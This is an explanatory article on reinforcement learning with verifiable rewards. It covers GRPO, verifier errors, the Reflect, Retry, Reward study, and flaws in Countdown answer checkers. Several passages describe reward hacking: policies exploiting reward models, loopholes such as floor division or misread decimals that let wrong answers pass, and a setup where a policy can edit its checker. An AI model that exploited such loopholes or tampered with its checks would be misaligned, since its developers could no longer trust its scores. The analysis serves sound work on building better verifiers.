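# Automatic verifiers as training rewards for function calls and equations, with and without reference answers

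## How an automatic check becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using a computer program, called the *verifier*, that scores the model's responses. The model writes several responses to a task, and the verifier returns a reward for each, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. A training algorithm then makes responses like the successful ones more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, the usual term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions.

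The method needs tasks on which a program can tell success from failure, but it doesn't need people to write worked solutions for the policy to copy or to read the responses. Function calls and equations are harder to mark than they look. They seem like good candidates because a tool either accepts a call or returns an error, and an equation is either right or wrong.

### One function call and one equation

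A language model on its own cannot look up the weather. Developers give it tools, and the model uses a tool by writing a *function call* (or tool call), a structured piece of text that names the tool and gives values for its parameters. Ordinary software reads the text, runs the tool and passes back the result. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, describe an automated pipeline that produced a public dataset of 60,000 such calls, and they print a simple entry. A user wants to know the weather in Palo Alto, and the model has one tool, `weather_api.get_current_weather`. The formal description of a tool is its *schema*. This one lists two parameters:

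| Parameter | Type | Required? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `location` | string | yes | a city or other place |
| `units` | string | no | temperature scale |

The dataset stores this call as the answer, in the text format JSON:

```json
{"name": "weather_api.get_current_weather",
 "arguments": {"location": "Palo Alto", "units": "Celsius"}}
```

A program can use the schema alone to check whether the text parses as JSON, whether the tool exists, whether the call supplies the required `location` as a string, and whether it contains any parameter that isn't in the schema. These checks don't establish that the call is the one the user needed.

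The equation task is a number puzzle called Countdown. In an example from *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025), the goal is to make 76 from the numbers 4, 73, 4 and 23, using the four basic operations and each number once. One solution is (23 × 4 − 73) × 4. Oumi (2025), an open-source toolkit for training models, includes a short checker for such puzzles. It checks that the numbers in the proposed expression match the list and that the expression's value equals the target. It needs no stored solution and accepts any expression that meets both conditions.

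### From verdicts to an update

Training repeats a short loop:

1. The training software takes a prompt from the dataset.
2. The policy writes a group of responses to it. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt yields different responses.
3. The verifier returns a reward for each response.
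4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters, and the loop starts again with the changed policy.

For the last step, much of the open work on RLVR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network beside the policy to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and takes the group's own average as the yardstick. If a group of $G$ responses earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of response $i$ is

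$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to the Countdown prompt and two of them solve it. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Two rewards lie 0.75 above the mean and six lie 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is 0.1875 and the standard deviation, its square root, is 0.433. Each successful response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58.

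A response with the rarer outcome gets an advantage of larger magnitude. If only one response in eight had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65 and each failure's −0.38. With seven successes, each success would have received +0.38 and the one failure −2.65.

The algorithm then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. In *DeepSeekMath*'s basic version, every token in a response receives the same advantage, because the check doesn't identify which steps were right or wrong. If a response makes its only mistake in the last of ten steps, all ten become less likely, while a lucky guess makes every step that led to it more likely.

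Two brakes keep the update small. Let $w$ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. The algorithm maximizes

$$\min\big(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where clip holds $w$ between the two limits. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising a token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. The other brake is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a saved earlier copy of itself.

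The model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. If all eight responses fail (mean 0) or all eight succeed (mean 1), every reward equals the mean, so every difference from it is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so practical versions add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that such groups are common even when the verifier is correct, and that one variant of GRPO filters them out.

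The arithmetic shows why they are common. A policy that solves a particular puzzle one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time. With sixteen attempts, the group size in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, this falls to 44%. With 64, as in *DeepSeekMath*, it is under 4%. Bigger groups take more computation, and no group size helps a policy that never succeeds. Even a perfect verifier is useful only on tasks that the current policy solves sometimes but not always.

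### Why programs replaced learned reward models

GRPO works with any source of reward. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a *reward model*, a neural network trained to score responses. Reward models were already the standard tool for teaching chatbots to write what people like, and they were trained on human preferences between responses.

The name RLVR comes from Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an openly documented recipe for training language models. They kept the existing training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. They used PPO; under GRPO the 10 would make no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Half of their roughly 30,000 prompts were math problems with stored answers, and the other half were instructions with a constraint that a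 purpose-written function could test.

The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the program's result, but the program's result alone worked better.

Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* applied the same idea at scale, using GRPO to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and an equally weighted one for putting its reasoning inside set tags. During training, its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

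*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using neural reward models for the reasoning tasks. Retraining them takes a lot of computation, and they are prone to *reward hacking*, in which the policy earns the reward without doing what the task's designer intended. A reward model only approximates human judgment, and training pushes the policy toward whatever the model overrates. The paper charts an example in which training against a reward model for helpfulness raised the reward while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The journal version (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*) adds that rewards assigned by a model become easier to exploit as training goes on.

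That chart, however, concerns a reward model for helpfulness, not mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* had used a learned reward model for math and improved its policy on every benchmark it reported, in a much smaller training run. The evidence supports preferring a program when training is long and a program can check the task, but it does not show that learned rewards always fail or that programs are safe.

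### When the verdict is wrong

A verifier can reward a wrong response (a *false positive*) or reject a correct one (a *false negative*).

In the weather example, a verifier that tests only whether the call runs will reward a request for Paris instead of Palo Alto, a false positive, because the service returns valid data for Paris. A verifier that requires an exact match with the stored call gives a false negative when the call has the right location but omits `units`. Omitting it is reasonable because the user never mentioned Celsius, the schema marks the parameter as optional, and someone asking about Palo Alto may well prefer Fahrenheit.

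In Countdown, a checker that only computed the value would reward 4 × (23 − 4), which equals the target of 76 but leaves out the 73. Oumi's checker avoids this by comparing the numbers in the answer with the numbers given, but this comparison can also cause a false negative. If the policy writes a correct expression and ends it with "= 76" inside the answer tags, the checker counts 76 as a fifth number and returns no reward, even though the policy was told to write an equation.

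Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the share of wrong responses that earn the reward, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct responses that do not. The proportion of rewards that go to correct responses depends on both rates and on how often the policy is correct. Suppose a policy solves 2% of its tasks, and the verifier accepts every correct response and 2% of the wrong ones. About half of the rewards then go to wrong responses, even though the verifier is right 98% of the time.

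Both definitions also depend on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the designer wanted sound reasoning, but a success if the designer wanted only the answer.

GRPO reinforces an output that was rewarded by mistake just as it reinforces a correct one. If one wrong output passes the check and the other seven in its group fail, it gets the full advantage of +2.65. The damage depends largely on whether the policy can learn to produce the same error again. A policy trained on the weather tool with the "does it run" check gets no extra reward for getting the city right, and reward hacking against a program usually starts from a gap like this.

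### Where the standard of correctness comes from

Every verifier compares a response with a standard, which in practice can come from the task statement, a stored reference answer, or the environment in which the response acts. The usual notation treats the standard as a stored answer. Gupta and Joshi write the verifier as a function of the prompt, the response and a reference, which may be an answer key or a set of tests. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) likewise sets the reward to 1 when the response is equivalent to the answer paired with the question.

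In Countdown, the verifier checks the answer against the target and permitted numbers in the prompt, so the policy has read everything the verifier will use. The term "ground truth" commonly means a stored correct answer, but it is also used for information already in the prompt. Oumi's code passes the target and the numbers to the checker in a variable called `ground_truth`. Lambert and colleagues describe all their prompts as having ground truth labels, including those where the verifier tests a constraint stated in the prompt. If an instruction requires a certain number of words, for example, a program can count them.

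To check answers to an arithmetic word problem, somebody must first solve it and store the result as a *reference answer*. The verifier can be no more reliable than that answer. The stored weather call is also a reference answer. Liu and colleagues had language models write both the user's question and the call. They then discarded entries whose call was badly formed or failed when run, and entries whose results didn't fit the question according to a second language model. Three people inspected 600 of the published entries and found minor problems in 28, such as inaccurate parameter values or too many calls. When a stored value is wrong, exact matching makes both kinds of error, rewarding the policy for repeating the mistake and rejecting the correct call.

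The environment is the software a function call acts on, such as a weather service or an airline's booking database. A verifier needs no stored answer to run the call there and see whether it succeeds, but a successful run proves only that the tool accepted the request. To check that a booking call did what the user asked, the verifier must compare the database with a required condition, such as a seat on Tuesday's flight in the user's name. Unless a program can derive that condition from the request, someone has to write it for each task. The written condition is then a reference answer that specifies the result but lets the policy choose the calls that produce it.

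Checks against the task statement need no labels, but checks against the environment can do without them only when testing whether a call ran. Bensal and colleagues give three examples of verifiers that can work without ground-truth labels: checking that an API call returns a valid response, that an equation evaluates to its target, or that code executes. Only the equation check comes close to showing whether the answer is correct. A valid response shows that the service accepted the call, and code that executes may still produce the wrong result.

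## One experiment on both tasks: Reflect, Retry, Reward

Bensal and colleagues at the software company Writer published "Reflect, Retry, Reward" in May 2025, naming it after the three steps of their method. The study trained models on function calls and equations, and suggested that a program could check both without labels. The researchers were interested in tasks where no worked solutions are available for training and even the largest models fail too often to produce them. The only information their method takes from outside the model is whether each attempt succeeded.

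### Rewarding only the reflection

Ordinary RLVR rewards the attempt itself. This method rewards a piece of text that the model writes between two attempts:

1. The model attempts the task. If the verifier accepts the answer, the process stops.
2. If the verifier rejects it, a prompt tells the model that it failed and asks for a short explanation of what went wrong. The prompt contains neither the right answer nor a hint about the mistake.
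3. The model tries the task again with its explanation, the *reflection*, still in the conversation.
4. If the verifier accepts the new answer, the training algorithm rewards the tokens of the reflection and no others.

Bensal and colleagues set the advantage to zero for every token outside the reflection, instead of giving every token the same advantage. GRPO's objective multiplies the probability ratio $w$ by the advantage $A$, so a token with $A = 0$ has no influence on the update. They implemented this by modifying the GRPO code in TRL, an open-source training library. The failed attempt becomes part of the prompt, and the reflection is the response that GRPO trains on. An added function generates the second attempt and passes the result to the reward function.

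Suppose the model writes eight reflections on one failed call, and the retry succeeds after two of them. Those two reflections get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, as in the Countdown example. The negative advantage makes those six less likely, so the paper's description of a failed retry as having no consequence is true only of the reward. Luck also affects which reflections get a positive advantage, because the retry is a random draw and can fail even after a useful reflection.

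Bensal and colleagues left the correct answer itself unrewarded because they wanted the model to become better at reflecting in general, not to specialize in one task.

### A dataset of failures

To save computation, the researchers trained each model only on tasks it had failed. Before training, they sampled up to 64 responses to each query from each model and kept the queries that produced failures. They took more samples from larger models, which fail less often. Because one wrong response is enough to include a query, the dataset can contain queries that a model answers correctly four times in five.

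Training used 256 failures per step and ran for up to 1,750 steps, though most models stopped improving much earlier. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) needed 100 steps and fewer than 2,000 different queries for function calling. Every Countdown run used fewer than 25,000 puzzles.

The failures in this setup come from the untrained model, so late in training the policy is still explaining mistakes that it may no longer make. For this reason, the setup is not quite "functionally equivalent" to learning from a live stream of successes and failures, as Bensal and colleagues call it.

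### An answer key for one task only

Unlike the Countdown verifier, the function-calling verifier needed labels. It checked whether the model's output exactly matched the call stored in the APIGen dataset, including the tool, parameter names and values. Reflect, Retry, Reward also suggests a label-free test for calls, which is to check whether the API returned a valid response, but the experiment did not use it.

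In the function-calling experiment, each of the 48,000 training queries came with a stored correct call. The experiment used these calls twice, first to find the failures and then to decide which reflections to reward. In a June 2025 post on Writer's website, Bensal and colleagues wrote that the method "avoids reliance on additional labeled datasets". For function calling, this is true only in the narrow sense that the model never reads the stored call and each attempt reveals a single bit about it.

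The weaker test would have changed the training, because a request for the wrong city's weather would pass, the process would stop at step 1, and the model would never reflect on the error. The function-calling results are therefore evidence about learning from a binary verdict based on an answer key, and provide little evidence about learning without one.

### The results

The study trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared them with some much larger models that it did not train. The test sets held 12,000 function-calling queries and 15,000 Countdown puzzles. This selection gives the percentage of tasks solved, and "within two tries" counts a task if either attempt passed. Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

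| Task and model | Untrained, first try | Untrained, within two tries | Trained, first try | Trained, within two tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Function calls (APIGen)** | | | | |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 32.6 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 73.7 | 76.6 | – | – |
| **Countdown** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 |
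| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.2 | 49.9 | – | – |

The abstract gives the largest gains as 18.1% for function calling and 34.7% for equations. These are percentage-point gains in second-try scores. Qwen2-1.5B rose from 34.8 to 52.9 on function calling, and Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 10.2 to 45.0 on equations (a gain of 34.8 from the rounded scores). On the first try, the same two models gained 16.0 and 28.9 points. The reported average gains, 9.0 points for function calling and 16.0 for Countdown, are also for second tries. The average first-try gains are 7.8 and 12.3 points.

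The paper also emphasizes that a trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat an untrained one ten times its size on both tasks. The smaller model won only with two tries, and its leads of 0.7 and 0.4 points could be chance on test sets of this size. With one try, the larger model led by 1.5 points on function calls and 3.6 on Countdown.

These averages leave out the models that didn't learn. Bensal and colleagues tried Qwen models with half a billion parameters and a Llama model with one billion, but found them too weak at both answering and reflecting and did not report their results. Llama-3.2-3B never learned to correct itself on function calls, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which improved at function calls, struggled with the equations. One reason is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every retry fails.

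### What a second try presupposes

A score that counts either attempt can't go down when the model gets another try. A second try also requires a way to detect that the first answer was wrong. This is realistic in Countdown, because whoever runs the model can check the answer against the question and ask again. For function calls, the verifier in the experiment compared the answer with a stored call, which doesn't exist for a real user's request. The first-try columns are therefore a better guide to how much a function-calling model would improve in use. That improvement was large for Qwen2-1.5B and between 3.8 and 5.8 points for the other three models.

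The tables also don't separate the value of reflecting from the value of simply trying again. *VRL-Bench* (2026), a study of agents with limited attempts, includes a control in which an agent retries without access to any reflections. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, had up to five tries at each of 100 questions from HotPotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. Its accuracy rose from 36% on the first try to 50% by the fifth.

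In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, the models' retries succeeded more often after training. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B's second try solved 4.5% of the puzzles it had failed on the first; after training, it solved 15.5%. Better reflections may be the reason, but a model that had improved at the puzzle would also succeed more often on a second try without reflection. Distinguishing these explanations would have required a control without reflections.

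### What the models learned

The improvement on first attempts is the most surprising result, because the training never rewarded them. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice at reflecting improved the models' reasoning more generally. A narrower possible explanation is that rewarding reflections teaches the task fairly directly, because a reflection can restate the task's rules or even contain a corrected answer, and the same parameters produce both reflections and answers.

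The breakdown of first-try errors on Countdown fits the narrower explanation better. After training, the share of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers that used the wrong numbers fell from 73.7% to 34.3%, while the share that used the right numbers but missed the target rose from 14.4% to 30.2%. Most of this model's improvement came from obeying an instruction that was already in the prompt. By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B's missed-target errors fell from 25.4% to 2.7%, but its wrong-number errors rose from 39.1% to 55.6%, even though the verifier rejects such answers. The figures for the two Llama models agree to within a tenth of a point in every category, before and after training, which is odd for models of such different sizes.

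On function calls, Qwen2-1.5B mainly became better at choosing the tool. Wrong choices fell from 33.9% to 21.3% of all answers, while parameter errors stayed at 25.3%. The model did make some progress on parameters, although the authors conclude that the smallest models hardly improved on them. An answer can only count as a parameter error if its tool and format are right, and more answers met that condition after training. Among those answers, the share with a parameter error fell from about 44% to 34%.

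Training on a narrow task can damage a model's other abilities, an effect known as *catastrophic forgetting*. To check for this, Bensal and colleagues ran ten trained models on four general benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HellaSwag (completing short passages using common sense). Only three of the 40 scores fell by more than a point. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on Countdown, lost 2.1 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.4 on GSM8K. No score rose by more than 0.8 points. These results are good evidence that the training did little harm. They are also evidence against the idea that reflection improved reasoning in general, since better reasoning should raise the mathematics scores.

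### Would ordinary GRPO have done as well?

The study has no baseline trained with ordinary GRPO, which would have rewarded successful attempts directly on the same data. Its results therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from the reflection and how much from reinforcement learning against a good verifier.

Other researchers have since trained some of the same models on Countdown. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used GRPO as a baseline for a method that makes random changes to a model's parameters and moves toward the changes that score well. The table shows their GRPO results, with groups of eight responses, next to the first-try results for reflection training.

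| Model | Reflection training, Bensal and colleagues | Ordinary GRPO, Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0 → 34.9 | 0.7 → 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.8 → 33.9 | 10.0 → 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 → 41.6 | 31.2 → 54.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1 → 8.8 | 3.2 → 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 → 8.8 | 8.1 → 49.9 |

The different starting points show that prompts and test conditions differed, and Qiu and colleagues searched for good GRPO settings for each model separately, so the comparison can't establish which method is better. Still, reflection training gave much higher accuracy than ordinary GRPO only for the smallest model, and both Llama models reached more than four times the accuracy with ordinary GRPO that they did with reflection training.

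The low GRPO figure for Qwen2.5-1.5B isn't an upper limit either. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) took a model of the same base family and size from 2% to 100% on three-number puzzles and from 0% to 82% on four-number puzzles. They used about 419,000 training puzzles, balanced to represent every form of solution well, and discarded unstable runs. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the public puzzle set that Bensal and colleagues had used, it ended much lower and never became reliable on most kinds of four-number puzzle. Training data can therefore matter as much as the choice of what to reward.

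Two smaller comparisons support the same conclusion. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B reached a reward score of 0.57 after 250 steps of GRPO. Accuracy made up 90% of the score and format the rest, so at least 52% of the answers must have been correct. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports a rise from 20.5% to 74.5% after GRPO training on only 200 puzzles.

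*R³L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication, but it tests an adapted version of the method, which adds the corrected attempts to the training group and so rewards more than the reflection. The paper compares this version with ordinary GRPO on three interactive environments and six mathematics benchmarks. Across three models and these nine tests, the adapted version beat ordinary GRPO in 16 cases and lost in 11. On GSM8K, it raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 47.4% to 67.2%, but a 7-billion-parameter model did worse with it (76.5%) than with ordinary GRPO (84.6%). The newer Qwen3-4B scored 92.0% with it and 93.4% without it.

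In the mathematics runs of *R³L*, the model also received more than a binary verdict. The guidance for each retry came from a comparison with the stored answer and indicated the type of error without revealing the answer. A reference answer can therefore influence training through the feedback as well as the reward.

### Later versions of the idea

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, by a separate team (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), rewards both attempts as well as the reflection, instead of only the reflection tokens. It then trains the model to produce the successful second attempt from the original question, without the reflection. This addresses the problem that a deployed model has no verifier to prompt a retry.

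Their experiments compare the full method with ordinary RLVR, given roughly equal computation, and with a version that keeps the second attempt but replaces the reflection with the record of the first attempt and a general instruction to improve. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Qwen3-4B scored 0.06 with ordinary RLVR, 0.59 with two attempts and no reflection, and 0.87 with the full method, so most of the gain came without reflection. In FrozenLake, where the model must cross a grid while avoiding holes, the version without reflection scored 0.60, below ordinary RLVR at 0.86, and the full method scored 0.94. Reflection helped in both games, but the environments also supplied written feedback, which is richer than the pass-or-fail verdict in the original study.

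*ReGRPO* (2026) first trains tool-using agents on supervised examples of failures, reflections and corrected actions, so that a weak model doesn't have to discover useful reflections by chance. It then uses GRPO, with the reflection as part of the sequence it optimizes. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trains on the model's retrospections without reinforcement learning, whether or not a revised attempt succeeds.

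The original study's baselines are already outdated. Bensal and colleagues chose older models to keep the test questions out of the models' training data, and the best of them on Countdown, Writer's own Palmyra X4, solved 46.8% of the puzzles on the first try. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) reports 98.9% on four-number puzzles for a model built and trained for that task alone. Five-number puzzles remain harder even for specialized systems. The one in *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) solves 99.5% of three-number puzzles but 44.4% of those with five.

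## Countdown: an equation checked against a number in the question

The Countdown puzzle comes from the numbers round of a television game show. According to *(The Final) Countdown* (2015), the show draws six numbers from a pool of 24, which holds 1 to 10 twice plus 25, 50, 75 and 100. Contestants combine them with the four basic operations to get as close as they can to a random target between 101 and 999. They may leave numbers unused, but they may not use fractions at any point, a rule that Chalkdust magazine's *counting countdowns* calls inexplicable.

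Pan, Zhang and colleagues adapted the game for language models in *TinyZero*, a small-scale reproduction of DeepSeek-R1-Zero that they released in January 2025. Their puzzles have three or four numbers, the answer must use all of them, and intermediate results can be fractions. They reported that reinforcement learning alone taught a model with 3 billion parameters to search for solutions and check its own work, and that anyone could repeat the experiment for less than $30.

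A few lines of code can check an answer to these puzzles, although finding one requires searching through many combinations. Many later studies have used the same puzzles. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), for example, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 20,000 of them with ordinary GRPO, which raised its score from 3.5% to 73.8% on a mixture of three- and four-number puzzles and from 1.3% to 51.1% on four-number puzzles alone.

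### The check, step by step

Oumi's checker is a slightly modified copy of TinyZero's reward function. It works in five steps:

1. It takes the last line of the response and extracts the last expression that stands between answer tags. If there is none, the reward is 0.
2. It collects every run of digits in the expression, sorts the resulting numbers and compares them with the sorted list from the puzzle. The two lists must be identical.
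3. It checks that the expression contains only digits, the characters `+`, `-`, `*` and `/`, parentheses, decimal points and spaces.
4. It runs the expression as Python code, with Python's built-in functions switched off.
5. It compares the result with the target and accepts a difference of less than 0.00001.

In the earlier puzzle, where the target is 76 and the numbers are 4, 73, 4 and 23, the answer 4 × (4 × 23 − 73) passes every step.

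Checkers differ in their rules. The one in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.countdown* lets an equation use each number at *most* once. The table applies both sets of rules to five answers.

| Answer | TinyZero's rules (Oumi's copy) | PyTorch's rules |
|---|---|---|
| `4 * (4 * 23 - 73)` | accepted | accepted |
| `4 * (23 - 4)` | rejected: 73 is missing | accepted |
| `4 * 23 - 4 * 4` | rejected: three 4s | rejected: three 4s |
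| `4 * (4 * 23 - 73) = 76` | rejected: 76 counts as a fifth number | rejected: `=` is not allowed |
| `73 + 4 + (-4 // 23)` | accepted | accepted |

TinyZero's prompt doesn't make clear whether the second answer is wrong. In the version Bensal and colleagues print, the equation must be one in which "each number can only be used once". A reader could easily think this allows leaving out the 73, as the television game does, but the verifier accepts only equations that use all four numbers.

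During training, a policy can learn the unstated rule by trial and error, because answers that omit a number never earn the full reward. An untrained model hasn't had that feedback, so its score depends partly on how it interprets the sentence. This may explain some of the wrong-number errors in the reflection study.

A more detailed prompt avoids the problem. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) uses the 24 game, which is similar to Countdown but always has 24 as the target. Its prompt requires every number to be used "once and only once", allows fractions in intermediate steps and forbids joining digits, such as making 12 from 1 and 2.

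### What the character filter lets through

The last answer in the table breaks the rules, yet both checkers accept it. The filter in step 3 checks only characters, and the permitted characters also form two other Python operators, `//` (division rounded down) and `**` (raising to a power). Here `//` rounds −4/23, about −0.17, down to −1, and 73 + 4 − 1 is 76.

Rounding down makes many puzzles easier, because dividing a smaller positive number by a larger one then gives 0. A policy can add `4 // 73` to an expression to use up two numbers it doesn't need. It can then solve a four-number puzzle whenever two of the numbers can reach the target by themselves.

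Both checkers also misread decimals. They find numbers by looking for runs of digits, so they count 7.5 as a 7 and a 5. Given 7, 5 and 4, they would accept 7.5 × 4 as a way of making 30, although no legal expression with those numbers equals 30. Powers can also stall the check without earning any reward. The answer `73 ** 23 ** 4 ** 4` passes the first three steps and starts a calculation too large to finish, and the function itself sets no time limit.

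These false positives occur in a checker that works as written, whereas in *Countdown-Code* (2026) the policy can edit the checker. GRPO can reinforce an expression that triggers a false positive only after the policy has written one, and a policy is unlikely to try floor division when the prompt lists four ordinary operations. A simple fix is for the checker to parse the expression into a tree, instead of filtering characters, and accept only whole numbers joined by the four permitted operations.

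The first step causes false negatives. If the model writes a correct expression and then adds a closing remark on a new line, Oumi's function finds no answer on the last line and returns 0. PyTorch's version searches the whole response but takes the first tagged answer, so a model that corrects itself in a second answer gets no credit for the correction.

### Rounding errors

Even a legal and correct expression can fail if the checker requires exact equality. For example, 8/(3 − 8/3) uses the numbers 8, 3, 8 and 3 and equals 24, because 3 − 8/3 is 1/3. But a computer normally stores fractions in floating-point form, which keeps about 16 significant digits. It stores 8/3 as slightly less than its true value, so 3 − 8/3 comes out slightly more than 1/3, and the final result is about 23.99999999999999. Programmers writing solvers for the 24 game ran into this problem and suggested these four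 digits as a test case (Rosetta Code, *Talk:24 game/Solve*, 2009).

TinyZero's tolerance of 0.00001 and PyTorch's of 0.000000001 are both far larger than the error, so both checkers accept the answer. In these puzzles, neither tolerance is large enough to admit a wrong answer that comes close to the target. The value of a legal expression is a fraction, and with four whole numbers below 100, the largest denominator that matters is 99 × (99 + 99), or 19,602. An expression that misses a whole-number target therefore misses it by at least 1/19,602, or about 0.00005, which is five times TinyZero's tolerance.

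A checker that uses exact fractions doesn't need a tolerance. The Python documentation's *Floating-Point Arithmetic* points to a standard module that stores 1/3 as the pair 1 and 3 instead of rounding it. A checker that parses the expression into a tree can use this module to compute every step, then test whether the result equals the target number.

Strict equality would mostly withhold rewards from one kind of correct answer, which the policy already struggles to produce. The expression 8/(3 − 8/3) has the form A/(B − C/D), which Park and colleagues found to be rare in ordinary Countdown datasets and hard to learn. Even after training on a balanced dataset, their 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in only 61% of the answers that divided one number by an expression made from the other three, compared with 88% of those that divided one pair of numbers by another.

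### Why no label is needed, and how easily a program could make one

*Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a paper on solving Countdown with a calculator, points out that the reward needs no human labels because the prompt contains everything the verifier uses.

A short program can also find the answers, so this is less remarkable than it sounds. Four numbers can be arranged in 24 orders. Each of the three gaps between them can hold any of four operations, which gives 64 combinations, and there are five ways to place the parentheses. Rosetta Code gives the total as 24 × 64 × 5, or 7,680 expressions, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. The same calculation gives 192 expressions for three numbers, 430,080 for five and about 31 million for six.

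Researchers have produced such answer keys. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) took 1,362 24-game puzzles from a dataset without solutions and used an algorithm to generate every solution. In *Countdown Numbers Game*, Colton recorded the best solution to each of the nearly 12 million puzzles possible in the television version.

Most Countdown datasets are built from the answers. In the usual procedure, which Park and colleagues describe, a program picks a random expression tree, fills it with random numbers and operations, and keeps the resulting expression if its value is a whole number from 1 to 99. The value becomes the target and the numbers become the puzzle, so every puzzle has at least one known solution, the expression it was made from.

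The procedure also affects which operations a policy practices. When the program draws its numbers from the same range as the target, about half of all additions and subtractions give a value in that range, but only about 5% of multiplications and divisions do. The filter therefore leaves mostly sums and differences, so a policy can score well on such a dataset and still be weak at division.

Checking against the target still has an advantage over storing one solution, because it accepts every correct expression. Park and colleagues count 120 ways to write the sum of four numbers by varying the order and parentheses. A verifier that required an exact match to the stored one would reject the other 119.

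Countdown is therefore good evidence that a policy can learn from a check alone, but weak evidence about problems that nobody can solve in advance. In harder problems of the same type, a proposed solution is still easy to check but a program can't find one by trying every possibility.

### Partial credit

With a reward of only 1 or 0, an answer one operation away from correct scores the same as nonsense. TinyZero's reward added a little partial credit. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) follows TinyZero's scheme and gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else.

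Implementations differ in what they count as the right format. Oumi's function gives no reward for format by default, but if a user turns the option on, any text between the answer tags qualifies, even a word. In *See Every Block Once* (2026), a response qualifies if the checker can extract an expression from it, even one that uses the wrong numbers. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the 0.1 reward only for an expression that uses the right numbers but misses the target.

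Under GRPO, this small format reward can have a large effect. Suppose all eight responses to a puzzle are wrong, but two are in the right format and earn 0.1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, those two get the same advantage, +1.73, as if they had solved the puzzle. Once every response has the right format, eight wrong answers all earn the same reward, so the group again provides no training signal.

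To reward more than format, a designer has to decide which wrong answers are nearly right. The television show awards points for landing within 10 of the target, and *ChainSearch* (2026) suggests a secondary reward on the same basis. But closeness in value can be misleading. In the running example, 4 × (4 × 23 + 73) would be correct with one sign changed, but its value is 660. The expression 73 + 4 − 4/23 is about 76.8, less than 1 from the target, but has little in common with the solution above.

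Three student projects for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning tested different kinds of partial credit on the same small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B:

- One student added a bonus for closeness in value. An answer that missed by 1 earned 0.14 instead of 0.1.
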